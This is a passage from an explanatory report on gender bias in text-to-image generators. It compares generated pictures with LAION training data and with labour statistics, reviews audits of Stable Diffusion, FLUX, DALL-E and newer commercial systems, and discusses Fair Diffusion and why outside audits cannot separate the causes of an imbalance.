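Gender bias did not grow steadily in any of the tests. When OpenCLIP had to find the picture that matched a caption, the accuracy gap between pictures of women and pictures of men narrowed on one test set as the share of generated pictures rose, and showed no clear trend on another. The captioning programs showed no trend for gender either. For one, a score for how far the captions exaggerated gender differences rose from 3.6 with only real photographs to 7.6 with 20% generated ones, then fell to 2.2 with only generated ones. Some other biases did grow. The accuracy gap between age groups widened, and one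 captioning program's skin-tone score rose from 1.1 to 3.1.

The study found that generated pictures did not consistently amplify bias, but later papers do not always report this accurately. Hakemi and colleagues, for example, cite it as suggesting that amplification is more serious than people had presumed and could cascade into future models.

Chen and colleagues offer two explanations, neither very reassuring. The real photographs were already unbalanced, with 7,466 pictures of men and 3,314 of women in one test set, so replacing them with equally unbalanced generated pictures might change little. Stable Diffusion 1.5 also tended to blur faces in groups, which may have kept the later models from learning gender from them. Chen and colleagues warn that better generators may remove this accidental protection. *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations* (2024),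 a related study of image classifiers, reports that after repeated rounds of adding generated pictures, the change in bias depended on the dataset, the type of network and the quality of the generator.

Neither study measured how the share of women changes when an image generator is trained on its own images. The effect of guidance could compound over repeated rounds of such training. Under the approximation for guidance, with w = 1 and an overall mix that stays at half women and half men, the share of men among engineers would rise from 75% to 90% after one round and to almost 99% after two. In practice, training sets would also contain many real photographs, which would slow the drift.

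## Comparisons of generated pictures with the training data

Outsiders usually cannot calculate a training baseline for a large image generator because most companies keep their training data secret. The main exception is Stable Diffusion, whose early versions were trained on LAION-5B, a dataset that researchers can search.

The measured amplification depends heavily on which training pictures are matched to each prompt. In the best-known comparison, Stable Diffusion appears to amplify gender imbalances by more than 12 percentage points on average. That figure falls by about two thirds when the comparison includes only training pictures whose captions resemble the prompts.

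### What outsiders can check

LAION-5B consists of captions and links, so researchers have to download the pictures from the original websites. Some links no longer work, which makes it impossible to rebuild the exact training set. LAION also withdrew the dataset in December 2023, when the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it contained links to suspected child sexual abuse material. LAION released a cleaned version called Re-LAION-5B in August 2024 (LAION, 2024). It has about 5.5 billion pairs of captions and links, and researchers must state their affiliation to get access.

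A sample from the whole dataset is only an approximate baseline, because Stable Diffusion trained more on some parts than on others. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* lists 237,000 training steps on the English part of LAION-5B, then 194,000 steps on 170 million high-resolution pictures. Version 1.4 finished its training with 225,000 steps on the "laion-aesthetics" subset, according to Hugging Face's *stable diffusion* page. If women make up a different share of the engineers in that subset than in the full dataset, a sample from the full dataset gives a slightly wrong baseline. The text encoder, CLIP, learned from separate data that is not public.

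### The first comparison

Seshadri and colleagues chose 62 occupations, from CEO and engineer to dietitian and receptionist. For each one, they searched the captions for the name of the job and took a random sample of 500 matching pictures. They then asked Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 for 500 pictures with each of four prompts:

- "A photo of the face of an engineer"
- "A portrait photo of an engineer"
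- "A photo of an engineer smiling"
- "A photo of an engineer at work"

This produced 248,000 pictures, all with the default guidance scale and 50 denoising steps. The team used CLIP as the gender classifier and applied the same single-face and confidence filters to the training and generated pictures. Seven people judged 200 of the pictures, and their majority answer matched CLIP's in 98% of cases.

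Across all occupations and prompts, the average of A (the amplification in percentage points) was 12.57 for version 1.4 and 12.07 for version 1.5. The 2023 preprint and the 2024 version published at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, give the same figures. Some individual gaps are very large. Women were 31.2% of the technicians in the training sample but only 0.6% of those version 1.4 generated with the "face" prompt. For nurses, the share of women rose from 88.8% to 100%.

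### Captions that reveal gender

This comparison is flawed because the captions often reveal the person's gender and the prompts never do. On average, 59.5% of the captions reveal it, through a word such as "woman", a pronoun or a first name.

Captions also seem to mention gender more often when it is unexpected. Among the training pictures of mechanics, 68% of the captions for women reveal gender, compared with 30% of those for men. Using only pictures with gender-neutral captions therefore lowers the training baseline for mechanics from 17.6% women to about 9%.

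The neutral captions are preferable because, like gender-neutral prompts, they leave the model to infer gender from the job or other details. If a caption reads "female mechanic", the model can link the woman in the picture to the word "female", so the example has less influence on what it produces for "mechanic" alone. If the caption mentions only a mechanic, the model can link the person's gender only to the job or to other details.

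Mechanics fit a broader pattern. Across the 62 occupations, captions were less likely to say that a person was a woman in jobs where women were more common, with a moderate correlation of −0.458. When Seshadri and colleagues kept only captions without gender information, average amplification in version 1.4 fell from 12.57 points to 8.66. This left an average of 202 pictures per occupation, so chance could move the baseline for a single job by up to about 7 points, though these errors largely average out across occupations.

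In the opening example of the paper by Seshadri and colleagues, women make up 25% of the engineers in the training pictures but only 10% in the generated ones. Among the training pictures of engineers, women make up 40% where the caption reveals gender and 10% where it does not. The model therefore exactly reproduces the bias in the pictures with neutral captions, and amplifies it only in comparison with the full set. Seshadri and colleagues liken this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses when the data is split into groups.

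### Captions that resemble the prompt

The same word can also refer to different people in captions and prompts. In the captions, "president" could mean the head of a basketball team's operations, a local business association or a cricket board. When prompted for the face of a president, the model mostly produced national leaders who looked like US presidents. These groups have different shares of women, so a gap between the training pictures and the generated ones is not evidence of amplification.

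To reduce such differences, the team used SBERT, a program that measures how similar sentences are, to select the 500 captions naming the job that were most similar to each prompt. They avoided CLIP for this step because Stable Diffusion uses it to process prompts, and its gender associations could have influenced the selection. Most of the selected pictures of presidents now showed world leaders, and those of teachers showed them in classrooms. Average amplification fell to 6.76 points, or to 4.35 when the team also removed captions that revealed gender.

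The table gives the results for version 1.4, in percentage points:

| Captions used for the baseline | Average of four prompts | "Face" prompt | "Portrait" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that name the job | 12.57 | 10.24 | 17.57 |
| Only those without gender information | 8.66 | 6.49 | 13.58 |
| Only those most similar to the prompt | 6.76 | 3.59 | 12.62 |
| Similar and without gender information | 4.35 | 1.11 | 8.72 |

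Version 1.5 followed the same pattern, falling from 12.07 to 3.59.

The remaining amplification is small enough to be due to chance for the "face" and "smiling" prompts, but not for the "portrait" and "at work" prompts. Seshadri and colleagues leave the amplification for the latter two unexplained, but suggest that subtler differences between captions and prompts may be involved. It could also come from the text encoder, which they could not separate from the rest of the model, or from guidance, which they did not vary.

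### Captions as prompts

The team then removed the mismatch completely by using the training captions as prompts. They generated ten pictures for each sampled caption and compared them with the original pictures. Average amplification fell to 0.68 points.

This figure overstates how faithful the model is. More than half of the captions reveal gender, and for those the generated person matched the original 98.41% of the time, which shows only that the model follows explicit instructions. Captions without gender information are a better test, although they can still include clues, such as a mention of a beard. The average for these captions was 2.05 points. Both averages were too large to be due to chance alone.

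To test whether the model did well by memorising pictures along with their captions, the team had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword the captions. Amplification hardly changed, at 0.69 points for all captions and 2.49 for those without gender information, so memorisation of exact wording is not the main reason the model did well.

These low figures seem to conflict with the evidence that guidance exaggerates imbalances, since the team used Stable Diffusion's default guidance throughout. One possible explanation is that guidance pushes different captions in different directions. Suppose that half the captions for a job describe clinics, where 80% of the people are women, and half describe workshops, where 20% are. Guidance could produce only women for the clinic captions and only men for the workshop captions, and the overall share of women would still be 50%. With a single short prompt, it would push the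 whole batch the same way. The team did not test this explanation, but the possibility means that a low average over many captions does not prove that the model reproduces the gender mix for each one.

### The wording of the prompt

Small changes in the prompt can reverse the majority. Version 1.4 produced these shares of women for four prompts about attorneys, who are 29.2% women in the training sample:

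| Prompt | Women generated |
|---|---|
| "A portrait photo of an attorney" | 9.4% |
| "A photo of the face of an attorney" | 42.8% |
| "A photo of an attorney smiling" | 43.1% |
| "A photo of an attorney at work" | 65.1% |

An audit would show strong amplification if it used only the "portrait" prompt, but a reduction if it used only the "face" prompt. The range is even wider for surgeons, from 15.6% women with the "portrait" prompt to 82.5% with the "face" and "at work" prompts.

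The "portrait" prompt shifts the generated pictures towards men overall. Seshadri and colleagues list the share of women in each of 62 occupations for version 1.4. These shares average about 45% in both the training pictures and the pictures generated with the "face" prompt, but 29% with the "portrait" prompt. In the training sample, 39 of the occupations are mostly male, so for most jobs a general shift towards men counts as amplification. The shift also gave 11 of the 23 mostly female occupations a male majority, which removed them from the calculation. The high figure of 17.57 points for this prompt therefore partly reflects the general shift towards men, and not only an exaggeration of each job's own imbalance.

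Prompt wording also affects the experiment on Stable Diffusion 2.1 by Roos and colleagues. They asked for "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and got between 1% and 5% women. Version 1.4 produced 8% women with the same wording but 47.7% with the "at work" prompt. Much of the imbalance in Roos and colleagues' pictures may therefore come from the word "portrait" rather than "lawyer", although version 2.1 may respond to wording differently.

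### Occupations that switched majority

The averages leave out occupations whose majority gender switched between the training pictures and the generated ones. In version 1.4, nine occupations switched with all four prompts. Assistants, athletes, authors and reporters went from mostly men to mostly women, while dentists, graphic designers, painters, supervisors and tutors went the other way. Seshadri and colleagues write that explaining these switches will take more research.

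With the "face" prompt alone, 14 of the 62 occupations switched. The shares in the paper make it possible to recalculate the average with those occupations included, using all captions that name the job:

| Method | Average for the "face" prompt |
|---|---|
| Leave out the 14 occupations | 10.2 points |
| Include them in the usual formula | 10.8 points |
| Include them, and count a switch as a fall in the original majority's share | 1.1 points |
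| Average the size of every shift, whatever its direction | 16.4 points |

The original majority grew in 41 of the 48 occupations that kept it, so amplification was common among them. But the occupations where the majority switched moved so far that, by the third method, they cancel nearly all of that amplification. For example, writers went from 30.2% women to 73.3%, and surgeons from 30.2% to 82.5%. On this evidence, version 1.4's output often differs greatly from its training data, but does not consistently exaggerate the imbalances in that data.

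### Mostly reproduction, but a larger imbalance for users

The matched comparisons are the better evidence of what the model does with its training data. They suggest that Stable Diffusion mostly reproduces the gender mix in training pictures whose captions resemble the prompt, and that the 12.57-point figure largely reflects a poor choice of baseline.

The larger figure is more relevant to what users receive. Users tend to type short prompts, and very few would write "Portrait of a salesperson standing in front of electrical wire spool". Someone who asks for a technician gets almost no women, although nearly a third of the technicians in the training sample are women. The result is the same for that user whether the model amplified a bias or most of the training pictures of these women had captions that mentioned gender.

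The two interpretations suggest different fixes. Adding more pictures of female mechanics may achieve little if every caption says "female mechanic", because the model can link those pictures to prompts that ask for a woman. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting training captions to resemble the prompts people actually use. They expect this to lower amplification but did not test it.

Some developers already replace web captions with machine-written ones, though for other reasons. *i1* (2026), a fully open recipe for training an image generator, uses a program to describe each picture and reports better results with several captions per picture. Outsiders could use the recipe to repeat the comparison on a newer system. The outcome would depend on how often the captions mention gender. If nearly all of them did, few neutral captions would remain to provide a baseline.

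Pictures from newer versions of Stable Diffusion still need to be compared with the training data. Gupta and Brown compare four generations of the model, but they use labour statistics rather than training data as their reference.

### Matching pictures instead of captions

In *Instructing Text-to-Image Generation Models on Fairness*, Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023) used CLIP instead of captions to find training pictures in LAION-5B that matched prompts such as "A photo of the face of a firefighter". They found 1.83 million pictures across about 150 occupations. They then used the same prompts to generate 250 pictures per occupation with Stable Diffusion 1.5, and used a program called FairFace to assign a perceived gender to the faces in both sets.

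A bias counted as reproduced if the generated share was within 4 percentage points of the training share. The model amplified the imbalance in 56% of occupations, reproduced it in 22% and reduced it in 22%. For example, it amplified the imbalance for firefighters, reproduced it for coaches and reduced it for designers. Teachers were almost balanced in the training pictures but not in the generated ones. The version published in 2024, *Auditing and instructing text-to-image generation models on fairness*, reports the same split and concludes that the biases "do not show a clear tendency".

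With 250 pictures, chance alone can move a share near 50% by about 6 points, which is more than the study's 4-point tolerance. Some occupations that the study counts as amplified or reduced may therefore be cases of reproduction.

Searching by picture avoids some problems with captions, such as captions that name a job the person does not have. It does not solve the gender-word problem, because the search also finds pictures whose captions say "female firefighter". It also introduces a new source of error, since CLIP has its own gender associations. In a separate test by Friedrich and colleagues, CLIP placed pictures of men closer to engineering and pictures of women closer to caregiving. If CLIP also rates men as better matches for "firefighter", the search will find too few women, which will make the baseline look more stereotyped than the data is and hide some amplification. The team set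 a low threshold for a match to limit this effect, but they acknowledge that it may still influence the results. Ambiguous words also caused errors, as when a search for the face of a "dishwasher" mostly found kitchen appliances.

### Fair Diffusion

The same papers introduce Fair Diffusion, a method for changing the gender mix without retraining the model. It adds a term to guidance, so that each round of noise removal steers the picture towards the prompt as usual and also towards "female person" and away from "male person", or the reverse. A random draw with equal odds decides the direction for each picture, so about half should show women. A user can choose other odds, such as 70 to 30. In everyday use, the program would use a lookup table to identify the prompts that need correction.

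Friedrich and colleagues applied the method to all 150 occupations. In the six they show in detail, the resulting share of women was between 46% and 54%. The median shares for mostly male and mostly female occupations also fell within that range, although some occupations remained outside it. The pictures kept most of their original composition. Other wordings of the instruction worked less well, and instructions for non-binary people gave unreliable results.

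Fair Diffusion breaks the link between the training data and the gender mix in the output. Suppose women are 89% of the nurses in the training pictures and 50% of those in the corrected model's output. The model would pass a deviation audit against an even split, but an audit against the training baseline would flag the intentional gap of 39 points. The lookup table also creates a risk for audits, because a model could do well on the occupations in the table while its behaviour for all others stayed the same.

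### Labels for nearly 200 million people

The studies described so far each looked at a limited set of occupations. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled an entire dataset in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. LAION-400M is an older collection of about 400 million captioned pictures, of which the team had downloaded 90.7%. A detection program drew boxes around the people in the pictures, and a classifier assigned a perceived gender to each person who was large enough to judge. This produced labels for 199,931,986 people in about 108 million pictures. About 42% were labelled as men and 35% as women. The remaining labels were for people whose gender was unclear or for boxes that contained people of both genders.

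The team then tested how well these data predict the output of Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4. They used 3,710 words for people, including occupations, social roles such as "homeowner", and adjectives. For each word, they took the pictures whose captions contained it, kept those that showed only women or only men, and calculated the share with women. They also generated 100 pictures per word from each model, 742,000 in total, with the prompt "A picture of a" followed by the word. The comparison excluded words with fewer than 100 matches in the dataset.

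The training shares predicted the generated shares fairly well. A straight line accounted for 64% of the variation in the generated shares for version 1.1 (R-squared = 0.64) and 63% for version 1.4 (R-squared = 0.63). A curved line accounted for only one to three percentage points more. Girrbach and colleagues say that, across Stable Diffusion and CLIP, the data can predict 60–70% of the models' gender bias.

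This is strong evidence that words associated with women in web data tend to produce pictures of women. But it does not measure amplification, because R-squared does not depend on how steep the line is. Imagine a model that always exaggerates the distance from an even split by half:

| Women in the training pictures | Women generated |
|---|---|
| 20% | 5% |
| 40% | 35% |
| 60% | 65% |
| 80% | 95% |

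These points lie on a straight line, so R-squared is 1, yet the average amplification is 10 points. A model that halved every imbalance would also have an R-squared of 1. The 60–70% figure therefore does not mean that the data causes that share of the bias and the model adds the rest.

The slope of the line is more informative than its R-squared. For the 62 occupations in the paper by Seshadri and colleagues, a line through the shares for version 1.4 and the "face" prompt has an R-squared of about 0.66, close to the figures from the larger study. Its slope is about 1.25, so a job with 10 points more women in the training pictures has, on average, about 12.5 points more in the generated ones. Amplification would produce a slope above 1. But this calculation uses all captions that name the job, so it includes the mismatch between captions and prompts. The comparison by Girrbach and colleagues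 has the same weakness because it does not separate captions that reveal gender from those that don't.

The study also uses LAION-400M for the comparison, although the Stable Diffusion models were trained on parts of LAION-5B, according to the paper's methods section and the model cards. The paper's introduction instead lists LAION-400M as the training data. The team expected the two collections to be similar, which is plausible because both come from the same kind of web crawl. Any difference between them would probably lower R-squared, so the link with the actual training data may be somewhat stronger than the study shows.

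A strong correlation also does not show that the training pictures caused the bias. CLIP's text encoder was trained on other web data that probably contains many of the same stereotypes, and it could have passed them on to Stable Diffusion even if the gender shares in LAION had been different. A direct test would be to change the share of women in the training pictures for some occupations, retrain the model with the same text encoder, and measure how much the share of women in the generated pictures changes.

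## Audits of image generators already in public use

Anyone who can send prompts to an image generator can audit it by counting the women and men in its pictures, even if the developer keeps the training data secret. Researchers have published such audits since 2022, mostly comparing the counts with US labour statistics. In most of them, women appear less often in the pictures than in the workforce, even for many jobs where most workers are women. But the pattern isn't universal. In early 2026, when a researcher asked two leading commercial systems for pictures of a person, one produced women more than nine times in ten and the other produced men about seven times in ten.

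### Three early audits

Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, tested Stable Diffusion on ten occupations. They generated 100 pictures for each with the prompt "A photo of the face of" followed by the job, classified gender with CLIP, and compared the results with US labour statistics for 2021. CLIP labelled every picture of a nurse, housekeeper or flight attendant as a woman, and it labelled software developers and chefs as men far more often than men appear in those jobs. For nurses, the excess was only about 13 percentage points, because about 87% of US nurses are women.

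*Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) was a later and much larger audit. It tested Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and OpenAI's DALL-E 2 on 146 occupations, with prompts such as "Photo portrait of a laboratory technician". Each system produced 210 pictures of laboratory technicians, the only job for which the paper gives a count. If every job had the same number, the three systems would have produced about 92,000 pictures in total.

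The team did not want to assign a gender to invented people, so they measured the gender mix indirectly, by having a program caption each picture and counting how often the captions mentioned a woman or a man. Among captions that mentioned gender, 38% mentioned a woman for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 33% for Stable Diffusion 2 and 20% for DALL-E 2. Women made up 47% of US workers in these occupations on average.

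For a second measure, they generated 2,040 pictures from prompts that named a gender, an ethnicity or both, and sorted them into 24 groups by visual similarity. They then counted how many of the pictures of workers resembled the groups in which the word "woman" was common in the prompts. The table shows the results for five equal bands of occupations:

| Occupations, by share of women in the US | US workforce | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL-E 2 |
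|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 7.5% | 8.5% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| Second fifth | 26.5% | 15.2% | 14.9% | 2.8% |
| Middle fifth | 47.1% | 32.2% | 23.1% | 6.0% |
| Fourth fifth | 68.4% | 54.3% | 46.3% | 21.6% |
| Highest fifth | 86.8% | 83.0% | 78.3% | 56.3% |

The share of women in Stable Diffusion 1.4's images was close to their share of the workforce in jobs held mostly by men or mostly by women, but lower in more balanced jobs. In DALL-E 2's images, it was lower throughout. These figures are approximate because some groups of images also contained pictures from other prompts. Every prompt also included the word "portrait", which Seshadri and colleagues later found made Stable Diffusion 1.4 generate a higher proportion of men, so different wording might have produced a smaller shortfall.

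The best-known early audit is Bloomberg's article *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse* (2023). Its reporters used Stable Diffusion to generate 300 pictures for each of 14 jobs, seven high-paying and seven low-paying, and for each of three words related to crime. They labelled the gender in all 5,100 pictures by eye and found almost three men for every woman. Women made up about 3% of the pictured judges, compared with 34% of judges in the US. According to *Stable Biases*, a summary of the analysis on an online course provider's forum, women made up 7% of the pictured doctors, compared with 39% of doctors in the US. Women were over-represented in four jobs, all low-paying: cashier, dishwasher, housekeeper and social worker.

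### "Amplification" without the training data

All three audits used labour statistics as their reference, so "amplification" in them means an imbalance larger than the workforce's, not the training data's. Bianchi and colleagues explicitly define stereotype amplification as the exaggeration of real-world links between social groups and roles. The forum summary is less careful, since its full title refers to biases in Stable Diffusion's "training data" although it describes a comparison with labour statistics.

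The choice of baseline can considerably change how much amplification an audit finds. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, the gender imbalance in generated pictures of engineers was 15 points larger than in the full training sample but only 6 points larger than in the US workforce.

Bloomberg defended its use of US figures by arguing that US data and images dominate the internet and that most of the captions in Stable Diffusion's training data are in English. This is a reason to prefer US statistics to another country's, but web pictures are not a random sample of workers. In *Bias in Generative AI*, Zhou, Abhishek and colleagues (2024) compared images from Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2 with both workforce figures and Google image results, and reported that the generators' gender bias exceeded that in both. Search results are probably closer to the training data than labour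 statistics are, but a search engine also selects and ranks what it shows.

### Five open models and 3,217 prompts

The broadest audit is *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), by some of the researchers who labelled the people in LAION-400M. Its 3,217 prompts covered 575 occupations, as well as 1,405 everyday activities, 737 places and 500 objects. Each prompt began with "a person" or one of four alternatives, such as "someone" or "a colleague".

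One audit covered two versions of FLUX.1 and three recent versions of Stable Diffusion, with 200 pictures generated per prompt by each model. It excluded pictures with no recognisable person and those that showed both women and men, which left about 2.29 million.

Men were the default in most situations, and the exceptions followed familiar stereotypes. Averaged over the five models, women appeared in about 88% of the pictures of baby care, 83% of shopping and 68% of laundry, but 9% of computer gaming, 8% of car maintenance and 3% of lawn mowing. They appeared in 24% of the pictures of financial activities in general, such as worrying about money. People shown with jewellery were usually women, while people shown with metal objects were usually men.

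Occupations gave the most extreme results. Images for most occupations showed almost only men, while those for nursing jobs averaged about 96% women. For objects, the most common result was around 40% women. Girrbach and colleagues point out that earlier research, by concentrating on occupations, had studied an unusually severe case. Audits based only on job titles may therefore overstate the imbalance that users see in other kinds of pictures.

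The five models ranked the prompts in a very similar order, and the larger models were not noticeably less biased than the smaller ones.

### FLUX and Stable Diffusion on jobs held mostly by women

For 365 of the occupations, the team could compare the pictures with the share of women in the US workforce. They split these jobs by majority gender, which gives 187 jobs with mostly men and 178 with mostly women, and checked whether each majority was larger or smaller in the pictures. The paper lists the results as percentages of all 365 jobs. Recalculated for each group, they are:

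| Model | Mostly male jobs that became more male | Mostly female jobs that became more female |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX-Schnell | 88% | 63% |
| FLUX | 86% | 61% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 85% | 53% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 79% | 42% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 82% | 41% |

All five models usually made mostly male jobs more male. The FLUX models also tended to make mostly female jobs more female, while the two Medium versions of Stable Diffusion more often added men to those jobs too. Girrbach and colleagues say all the Stable Diffusion models follow this second pattern, but their own figures show that the Large version made slightly more than half of the mostly female jobs more female.

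These percentages show only the direction of each change. A drop from 87% women to 85% in a job counts as a reduction in bias, and so does a drop from 60% to 5%. A lower figure in the last column is therefore not necessarily an improvement, because some of those female majorities may have disappeared.

The difference between the two families may not come entirely from the models, because the team didn't use the same prompt wording and guidance for all of them, and both can change the share of women. The team added "a high-quality picture of" to the prompts for Stable Diffusion because it improved the pictures, but didn't add it for FLUX. They also used each developer's recommended guidance, which ranged from 3.5 to 7.0 for the Stable Diffusion models. FLUX-Schnell strengthened majorities most often even though it ran with guidance off. Guidance could still be a cause, because the developer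 trained FLUX-Schnell to imitate a slower model, and it may have learned the effects of guidance that way.

### Four generations of Stable Diffusion

Gupta and Brown tested whether newer versions of one model family are fairer. They generated 100 pictures for each of 20 occupations with each of four versions, 8,000 in total, and divided each set of 100 among five prompt wordings.

| Version | Men in all pictures | Average distance from an even split | Average gap from the US share of women |
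|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 77.0% | 28.9 points | −27.1 points |
| 2.1 | 77.3% | 31.5 points | −27.6 points |
| SDXL | 81.0% | 32.5 points | −31.2 points |
| 3 Medium | 70.1% | 29.1 points | −20.4 points |

The gender balance in version 3 Medium's images is clearly the closest to that of the US workforce, but it is no closer to an even split than that of version 1.5, released about two years earlier. Version 3 Medium showed more women in jobs such as teaching and social work, while the share of men among its pilots rose to 98%, from 80–88% in the earlier versions. The results also became more sensitive to wording, with the typical spread between the five prompts rising from 9.6 points in version 1.5 to 13.3 in version 3 Medium.

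Gupta and Brown used the same image size and a guidance scale of 7.5 for every version. This makes the comparison consistent but not entirely fair, because SDXL and version 3 Medium are designed for larger images, and a different guidance scale could change the ranking.

Gupta and Brown's result for social workers conflicts with Bloomberg's. Bloomberg found a higher share of women than in the US workforce, where it is about 82%, while Gupta and Brown found fewer than 30% women in the three older versions. Differences in the prompts or model versions could explain part of this gap. The labelling may also have contributed. Bloomberg's reporters labelled each picture by eye because gender classifiers often mistake women of colour for men, while Gupta and Brown used the program DeepFace. Both audits found that many of the generated social workers were not white.

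### Commercial systems

Audits of commercial generators tend to be smaller, and their results are less consistent. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) compared pictures from OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and from Ideogram, a Canadian company's generator, with Finnish labour statistics. Ideogram matched the statistics in all five bands of occupations, and 52.6% of its 291 pictures showed women. DALL-E 3 showed women in only two pictures (3.2%) for jobs that are gender-balanced in Finland, and in fewer than half of its pictures for jobs in which more than 90% of workers are women.

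Another comparison, *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025), makes DALL-E 3 look less biased. It covered 30 professions with 50 pictures each from DALL-E 3, Meta's Emu, SDXL and Stable Cascade, and found that no model was consistently closest to an even gender split. The two studies used different professions and points of reference, so their different results don't necessarily mean that DALL-E 3 changed.

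In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) tested two newer systems, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. The audit used four differently worded requests for a human being, each followed by the word "photorealistic" and none mentioning an occupation. Balestri sent each prompt 400 times to each system through its API, with the default settings, and labelled the 3,200 pictures with DeepFace.

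| Prompt | Women, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | Women, GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 86.5% | 0.8% |
| "a person" | 99.0% | 36.2% |
| "an individual" | 89.8% | 8.0% |
| "someone" | 99.5% | 72.5% |
| All four | 93.7% | 29.4% |

With 400 pictures per prompt, chance can account for about 5 points at most, so it does not explain these differences. The average over the two systems would be 61.5% women, which looks fairly balanced but is not close to the figure for either system. For GPT Image 1.5, even the average over the four prompts is misleading, because replacing "a human being" with "someone" raised the share of women from almost none to a large majority.

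Balestri suggests that Google may have overcorrected for a male bias in its data, while GPT Image 1.5 may follow its web data more closely. The audit did not test either explanation, and its other results give some reason to doubt the first. DeepFace labelled 95.9% of the people in Gemini's images as white, and a deliberate effort to make the images more diverse would presumably have affected race as well as gender.

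In *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI*, Kamali, Nasiri and Kamali (2026) used Midjourney to generate two pictures for each of 67 occupations, one from a prompt that named the job and one from a prompt that described it. Men appeared in 82.1% of the first set and 65.7% of the second. One picture per prompt is too few to estimate the share of women for any single job, but the overall difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because 13 occupations switched from a man to a woman when the prompt described the job and only two switched the other way.

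Kamali and colleagues conclude that describing a role rather than naming it weakens the male default, but other differences between the prompts in their example may have contributed. The first prompt was "portrait of a doctor" and the second was "someone who helps people in hospital", which could describe a nurse. The second prompt also drops "portrait", which favoured men in Stable Diffusion 1.4, and adds "someone", which favoured women in GPT Image 1.5.

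*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 generators, including GPT Image 2 and Midjourney v8, mainly to measure how attractive the generated people looked. Its prompts specified each person's sex, so the results do not show which gender these systems choose by default. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) compared five generators, including Midjourney v6.1 and DALL-E 3, and also asked people to judge the bias in the pictures. Those judgements agreed only partly with the standard automatic measures.

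### Which of these systems use diffusion

Not every system in these audits is a diffusion model, and some companies do not disclose how their systems work:

| System | How it makes pictures |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion (all versions), Stable Cascade, FLUX, DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3, Emu | Diffusion |
| GPT-image-1 | Autoregressive, according to OpenAI |
| GPT Image 1.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, Midjourney, Ideogram | Not disclosed in enough detail to tell |

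An autoregressive model predicts each piece of an image from the pieces before it, much as a language model writes text. Findings about guidance or the number of denoising steps may not apply to such a model.

Gupta and Brown ran a small test of GPT-image-1, with 20 pictures for each of five occupations. The pictures showed 68.5% men, compared with 84.5% for the four Stable Diffusion versions. But they chose the five occupations on which the Stable Diffusion models were most stereotyped, which favours any system tested afterwards. The result is therefore weak evidence that GPT-image-1 is less biased, and it provides no evidence that its different design is the reason.

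### Causes that an outside audit cannot separate

Audits of generators in public use measure the images users receive, which reflect every step between the prompt and the picture. This makes the audits the most relevant evidence for someone choosing a generator for a textbook or an advertising campaign, but it also means they can't show where an imbalance comes from.

If a generator shows women in 5% of its pictures of surgeons, the cause could be the training pictures, the text encoder or guidance. The company may also rewrite prompts before they reach the model, or block some of the finished pictures. Each cause needs a different repair, and their effects can cancel out. If the model alone would show 5% women, the company could raise that to 50% by adding "female" to some of the prompts, and an outsider would see only the 50%.

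Changes made after a model's original training can matter as much as the original data. Luccioni and colleagues also tested 11 popular models that other developers had adapted from Stable Diffusion. The gender mix of the images varied with how each developer had adapted the model.

Alvero and colleagues note that a new release of a commercial system can change the training data, filtering, architecture and adjustment to users' preferences all at once. If the share of women in its images rises from one version to the next, an outsider cannot tell which change was responsible.

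With an open model, researchers can vary one part at a time, as Kim and colleagues did with guidance. Luccioni and colleagues were reasonably confident that nothing hidden had affected their results for Stable Diffusion. For DALL-E 2, they had to assume that the pictures came from their unaltered prompts. OpenAI announced in July 2022 that it had added a technique to make the people in DALL-E 2's pictures more diverse, and many observers suspected that the technique added words to prompts.

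### Repeating an audit after an update

A company can change its image generator without announcing it, so an audit may describe a version that is no longer in use. Luccioni and colleagues could not tell whether they were using the same version of DALL-E 2 from one day to the next. Balestri limits the results for Gemini and GPT Image to the versions available on 28 January 2026.

Early audits of DALL-E 2 reached conflicting results. Bianchi and colleagues found that its pictures for occupation prompts included a range of skin tones and both masculine and feminine features, which they attributed to OpenAI's safeguards. Luccioni and colleagues found that DALL-E 2 underrepresented women more than the other two systems they tested. OpenAI may have changed the system between the two studies, or it may have treated prompts from its website differently from those sent through its programming interface.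 The studies' choices of occupations and prompts could also explain the difference. Nobody outside OpenAI can now run both tests on the 2022 version, but researchers who kept a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the original settings can still repeat an audit of that model.

Even when an audit can be repeated, small samples make changes hard to detect. If two audits of an unchanged system each use 400 pictures for a prompt, chance alone can make the shares of women differ by about 7 points. With 20 pictures per occupation, as in the test of GPT-image-1, the difference can reach about 30 points, so auditors might not be able to tell if an update had changed an even split to 70% men.

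## Differences in how women and men are depicted

A generator that produces 50 women and 50 men for "engineer" passes an audit that checks for an even split, even if every man is repairing a machine and every woman is smiling at the camera. Counting women and men also can't detect such differences when the user specifies a gender, because someone who asks for a woman engineer for a recruitment poster will nearly always get one.

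Tests of open models have found that men more often appear at work and women more often pose, and that their clothes and the objects around them also differ. Researchers don't yet know whether these differences are larger than those in the training pictures.

### Changing only the gender word

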